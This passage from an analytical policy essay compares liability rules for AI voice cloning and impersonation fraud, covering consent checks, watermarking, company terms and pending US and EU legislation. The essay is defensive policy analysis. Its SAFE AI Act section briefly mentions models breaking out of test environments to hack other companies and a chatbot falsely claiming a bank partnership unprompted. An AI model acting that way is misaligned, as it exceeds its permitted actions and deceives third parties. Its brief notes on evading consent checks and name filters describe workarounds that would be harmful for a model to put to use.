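| C, United States | Liable to the relatives for fraud. Settled | Open whether Section 230 applies and whether a negligence claim could succeed | Probably not liable to the relatives for carrying the call. Mostly settled | Open, and harder to prove than a claim against the deployer |
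| C, United Kingdom | Liable to the relatives for fraud. Settled | Not liable as an accessory without knowledge: settled. Negligence: open | Probably not liable for carrying the call. Mostly settled | Open, and harder to prove than a claim against the deployer |

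## What duties should developers have to prevent impersonation?

For most impersonation, the best rule is a duty of reasonable care, because it can require more of a company that clones voices on demand than of one whose model only writes text. Legislators and campaigners have proposed four other rules: liability only for intended harm, removal after notice, a ban on tools made mainly for impersonation, and strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the developer was.

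### Liability only for intent

Under this rule, a developer would be liable only for impersonation it intended. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, and some legislators want a version of it for AI.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of the most advanced AI models from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm means something like 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so the bill would rarely apply to impersonation. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar arrangement in a 2025 federal bill, which VentureBeat (2025) describes as a conditional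 liability shield for developers that disclose information about their models' training.

The argument for holding developers liable only for intentional wrongdoing is that the criminal deserves the blame and honest companies need predictable rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly for restraint, because he thinks the general law of fraud, contract and tort can already handle AI and statutes written for one technology tend to entrench large companies. But ordinary tort law includes negligence, so his argument doesn't support limiting liability to intentional wrongdoing.

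An intent rule would require very little of developers, because a voice-cloning company that never asks whose voice a customer has uploaded doesn't intend any particular fraud. Requiring the company to publish a safety report wouldn't stop the caller in Case C, who uses a private person's cloned voice to ask relatives for money. If legislators want to offer developers immunity in exchange for safeguards, they should ask for a working consent check.

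### Removal after notice

The NO FAKES bill would apply this rule to platforms. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that some platforms may adopt the bill's takedown process even if the bill fails. A similar duty would require developers to delete a clone after a complaint, close the account in serious cases and refuse to make the same clone again.

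This is fair to developers, who can't know about every misuse in advance, and it works for imitations that stay online. The singer in Case A can find the headphone commercial that uses her cloned voice and complain. But the call in Case C is over in minutes, and the relatives don't know which company supplied the voice.

The rule also puts most of the burden on victims. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, describe the same problem with letting artists opt out of AI training. No artist can find every copy of their work online or opt out of every AI system, and developers control whether an opt-out has any effect.

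### A ban on tools made for impersonation

Tennessee has adopted this rule, and the NO FAKES bill contains a version of it. Record companies and performers have campaigned for both. A developer would have to drop any app built to copy one star's voice, and the federal bill would also limit how developers advertise general-purpose tools.

The rule is easy to defend because such products have few honest uses. But it barely affects general cloning services, and the caller in Case C needs nothing more than such a service.

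### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Legal scholars often argue that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, an idea associated with Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, has similarly asked whether some companies should bear more responsibility for the risks of AI because they are better able to identify and reduce them.

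The figures in this example are invented. A consent check costs a voice-cloning company $0.50 per clone. One clone in 2,000 is used for fraud, with an average loss of $5,000, so the expected loss is $2.50 per clone. The check stops 60% of these frauds, which saves an average of $1.50 per clone. The net gain is $1.00 per clone, so the check is worth requiring. Over a million clones, the company would spend $500,000 to prevent 300 frauds and $1.5 million in losses.

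The result depends heavily on the figures. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Invented change | Loss prevented per clone | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | Yes |
| One clone in 10,000 is used for fraud | $0.30 | No |
| The average loss is $1,500 | $0.45 | No |
| The check stops only 15% of frauds | $0.38 | No |
| Three-quarters of the blocked fraudsters succeed with another tool | $0.38 | No |

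The cost should also include the inconvenience to honest customers. If each of them spends time worth $1.10 reading out a consent statement, the full cost is $1.60 and the original check is no longer worth requiring. Whether a check is worth requiring depends heavily on the share of clones used for fraud, which is hard to measure because victims rarely learn which tool the caller used.

Someone other than the developer can sometimes prevent impersonation more easily. In Case A, the headphone company could have asked the singer. In Case B, where a chatbot falsely claims to act for a bank, the company hosting the site may be better placed to check who runs it than the developer of the underlying text model. The argument for a duty on developers is strongest in Case C, because a voice-cloning company handles every clone it makes, while few families will think to agree on a password before the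 call.

### Reasonable care

American courts already use this kind of comparison in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If AI developers owed a duty of care, courts would weigh the burden of consent checks and other safeguards against the expected harm in much the same way.

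Legal duties for AI developers have support in both US parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators in September also wanted a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would override state AI laws. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead apply product liability law to AI. Attorneys general and private claimants could then sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

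An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of court judgments and costly settlements can push AI companies toward safer practices. That threat works only if the company has enough money to lose. A startup with as little money as Lovo might reasonably expect to go bankrupt before it paid a large award. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would have its own reasons to ask about consent checks.

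A duty of care is also vague. A developer may not learn whether its precautions were adequate until a court decides years later. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by setting minimum precautions for particular products, such as a consent check for any service that clones a voice from a recording. The general duty would still apply to a company that took those precautions but ignored clear warnings about a customer.

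The relatives in Case C would need two further changes to the law. American negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and it seldom makes one person responsible for another's crime. A statute that only requires developers to take reasonable care could leave both obstacles in place. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, announced in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

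### Strict liability

Strict liability would make developers, rather than victims, pay for the frauds that get past a reasonable check. In the invented example, a company without a check would owe victims $2.50 per clone. With one, it would spend $0.50 on the check and owe $1.00 for the remaining frauds, so it would adopt the check without being told to and have a reason to look for a better one. Under a duty of reasonable care, the company would spend only the $0.50, and the victims would bear the other $1.00.

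The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that imposes strict liability for catastrophic harms caused by frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. The bill wouldn't help in Case C, because a phone call that costs a family its savings isn't a catastrophe in this sense.

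Extending strict liability to ordinary impersonation would raise the price of voice cloning for honest customers, though victims arguably shouldn't have to subsidize those customers. Proof is a bigger problem, because the relatives would still have to show which company's tool produced the voice, and they probably have no recording of the call.

A compensation fund would avoid this difficulty. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits, immunity in exchange for safeguards, and no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. In the example, a levy of $1.00 per clone would cover the losses that the check didn't prevent. But a flat levy would charge careful and careless companies the same amount, so it wouldn't encourage anyone to improve.

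The EU already has strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses such as stolen savings. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by this withdrawal, amid renewed calls for legislation.

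### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, contains the strongest liability rule now before Congress. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

This rule seems to be aimed at AI agents that cause harm on their own. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs refers to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The rule could also apply if an honest loan website's chatbot, without being told to, claimed that the site was a bank's official partner. The bank would be a third party, and nobody would have intended the claim.

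The rule fits Cases A and C much less well, because the headphone company and the caller both get the imitation they asked for. Calling a requested clone the model's own unintended action would stretch the rule's wording, though a claimant could argue that the developer didn't intend it. The bill also covers only frontier models, which probably excludes most specialist voice-cloning companies.

Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. The bill wouldn't stop states from adopting stronger rules, so a state could require consent for voice cloning in the meantime.

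### How easy is it to clone a stranger's voice?

Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, tried to find out in March 2025. Its researchers used six services to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. Four of them failed to take basic steps to stop unauthorized cloning, according to Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*

IT Brew (2025) reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box confirming they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar statement. Descript asked the researchers to record themselves reading a consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this would be easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were also slightly better than a tick box, but not reliable. According to Claburn, writing for The Register, four of the six companies, including Descript,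 asked only for a name and an email address to open an account.

The test shows that cloning someone without permission was easy, but it did not measure how often criminals did so. It is also 21 months old, and the companies may have changed their procedures since.

Consumer Reports argues that products with so few safeguards may already violate consumer-protection law, and in a petition it asked state attorneys general to investigate the companies (Consumer Reports, 2025). It also urged the FTC to finish its rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud. The last request is modest because a company that relies on a tick box may know nothing about its customers.

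### Safeguards and ways around them

A developer can combine several safeguards, and each has a different weakness.

- Proof of consent. The service can ask the speaker to read a new, randomly chosen sentence and compare the recording with the uploaded voice. A fraudster could create that recording with another company's clone, so the check works best if it also looks for synthetic speech and allows little time to respond.
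- Blocked names and voices. A music or image generator can refuse prompts that name a celebrity, but users can misspell the name or describe the person. A voice service can compare uploads with stored samples of voices it won't clone. This protects people on the list, and the private person in Case C probably isn't on it.
- Refusal to claim a false identity. A developer can train a chatbot not to say that it works for a bank. The real bank, however, needs a chatbot that does say so. The developer would have to verify business customers before lifting the restriction, and it can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves.
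- Record-keeping. If a company keeps a customer's payment details and a log of each clone, investigators can trace a recording to an account. Criminals can use stolen cards, and the records create a privacy risk for everyone else, so the company should delete them after a fixed period.
- Complaint channels. A person whose voice has been cloned needs a way to complain without opening an account, and a bank needs a contact who can act within hours. A complaint also gives the company specific knowledge, which can make it liable if it does nothing. Some companies may therefore prefer to make complaining difficult, and that is a good reason to require a channel by law.

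Consumer Reports recommended several of these measures, including requiring a unique consent script and collecting payment details for tracing, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). The consent check deserves priority because it applies before harm occurs and protects people who aren't famous.

Even genuine consent can be too narrow or too broad. In early 2025, the train company ScotRail introduced announcements in a synthetic voice from ReadSpeaker. According to Pavis and Lees, in *AI human avatars*, the voice was a clone of the Scottish actor Gayanne Potter, used without her knowledge or consent. They recommend standards for organizations buying such tools that would have prompted ScotRail to ask where the voice came from. They also describe "buy-out" contracts that require workers to sign away rights in their likeness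 forever, often as a condition of getting the job. A clone made under such a contract would pass a consent check.

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose checking consent each time a user requests an output. A singer could allow her voice in private, noncommercial songs but not in advertisements, and software would compare each request with her conditions. This would handle partial permission much better than a single yes or no. The check still depends on users being honest about how they plan to use the output, because the same audio file can go into a birthday message or a headphone commercial.

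### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format so others can detect that it is artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of costs and the state of the art. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplies. It has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026 and to older ones since December 2.

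The European Commission arranged for a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers can comply. The first draft, published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was good enough. One layer is metadata, a signed record of the file's origin that is attached to the file. Another is a watermark, a pattern in the sound or picture that software can detect but people can't. Drafting continued into 2026, so developers should check the current text.

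Metadata often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads a file to a platform that strips it out. A watermark can survive this, but heavy compression or re-recording may damage it, and short passages of text leave little room for one. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may also be able to turn the watermark off.

A mark is also useful only if someone checks for it. A platform could scan the advertisement in Case A and find that the voice is synthetic, but the mark wouldn't show whether the singer had agreed. In Case C, the relatives hear the voice over a phone line and have no detector. Phone companies could in principle scan calls, but that would mean analyzing private conversations. Marking is therefore more useful for tracing and labeling published media than for stopping fraud.

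### What the large companies' rules allow

The largest AI companies ban some impersonation in their terms, but they define it differently. In late 2025, OpenAI prohibited using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. Google prohibited impersonating a living or dead person, without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive. Both rules resemble trademark law more than publicity law, because they depend on whether anyone is misled. As worded, they might have allowed a clearly labeled clone of the singer, even though she could sue over it.

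Anthropic's rules, which were more relevant to chatbots, prohibited using its models to convince people they were talking to a human and required businesses to disclose that their public chatbots were AI. ElevenLabs prohibited unauthorized cloning and blocked the voices of some political candidates. Yet it was one of the companies that accepted a tick box in the Consumer Reports test, so a company's written rules are poor evidence of what its product will do.

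OpenAI changed its approach to likenesses soon after it launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Living people had to record themselves and give permission before others could put them in videos, but users could freely depict historical figures. On October 16, after disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. spread, OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same protection.

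Four days later, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and others. Cranston's voice and likeness had appeared in Sora videos without his permission, despite the consent rule for living people, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. These changes took three weeks, which suggests better protection was feasible at launch. They came after pressure from a famous family and a powerful union, and a private person would have had much less influence.

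### Would these duties block satire or favor large companies?

Strict consent rules would block some lawful satire. Christopher Kohls didn't have Kamala Harris's permission to clone her voice for his parody, and she was unlikely to give it. The proposal from Hutiri and colleagues would also block such satire, because it would bar an imitation until the person opted in. Companies are free to adopt that rule for their own products, but a law that forced every developer to block unauthorized imitations would be much more vulnerable under the First Amendment, as California's election law was.

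A duty of reasonable care could allow satire by letting developers accept a public figure's voice for commentary without that person's consent, as long as they marked the output and kept a record of who made it. The record has a drawback, because a satirist who mocks a powerful politician may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Developers could keep the satirist's identity confidential unless a court ordered disclosure.

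Dickinson's warning about entrenchment is persuasive for rules with large fixed costs, such as annual audits, which a company with five employees can't easily afford. It applies less to consent checks, because much of their cost rises with the number of clones. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since fraudsters could use the exempt services, and Lovo's size didn't make its alleged conduct any less harmful to the actors.

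Openly released models are harder to regulate because the developer can't check consent after someone downloads them. The developer can still take precautions before release, for example by withholding the component that copies a new speaker's voice from a short sample. According to Claburn, the researcher who wrote the Consumer Reports study accepted that open-source tools complicate matters but thought company safeguards were still worthwhile.

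The AI LEAD Act defines a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a product, according to a section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, so it could cover someone who trains an open model to imitate the singer. A second model bill, on product liability, from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the original developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. Training a voice model on a new voice is foreseeable, so the original developer could remain liable under that bill. That liability would encourage caution before release but might also stop some developers from publishing useful voice models for people who have lost their speech.

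Some fraudsters will move to less careful suppliers under any rule. In the invented example, the check is worthwhile unless more than two-thirds of the people it blocks succeed elsewhere. If only one company has a check, most of them probably will succeed elsewhere, because other services are easy to find. A duty on every company that sells cloning in a country would leave fraudsters with foreign services and open models, which take more effort to find or run. The extra effort would deter casual offenders more than organized gangs.
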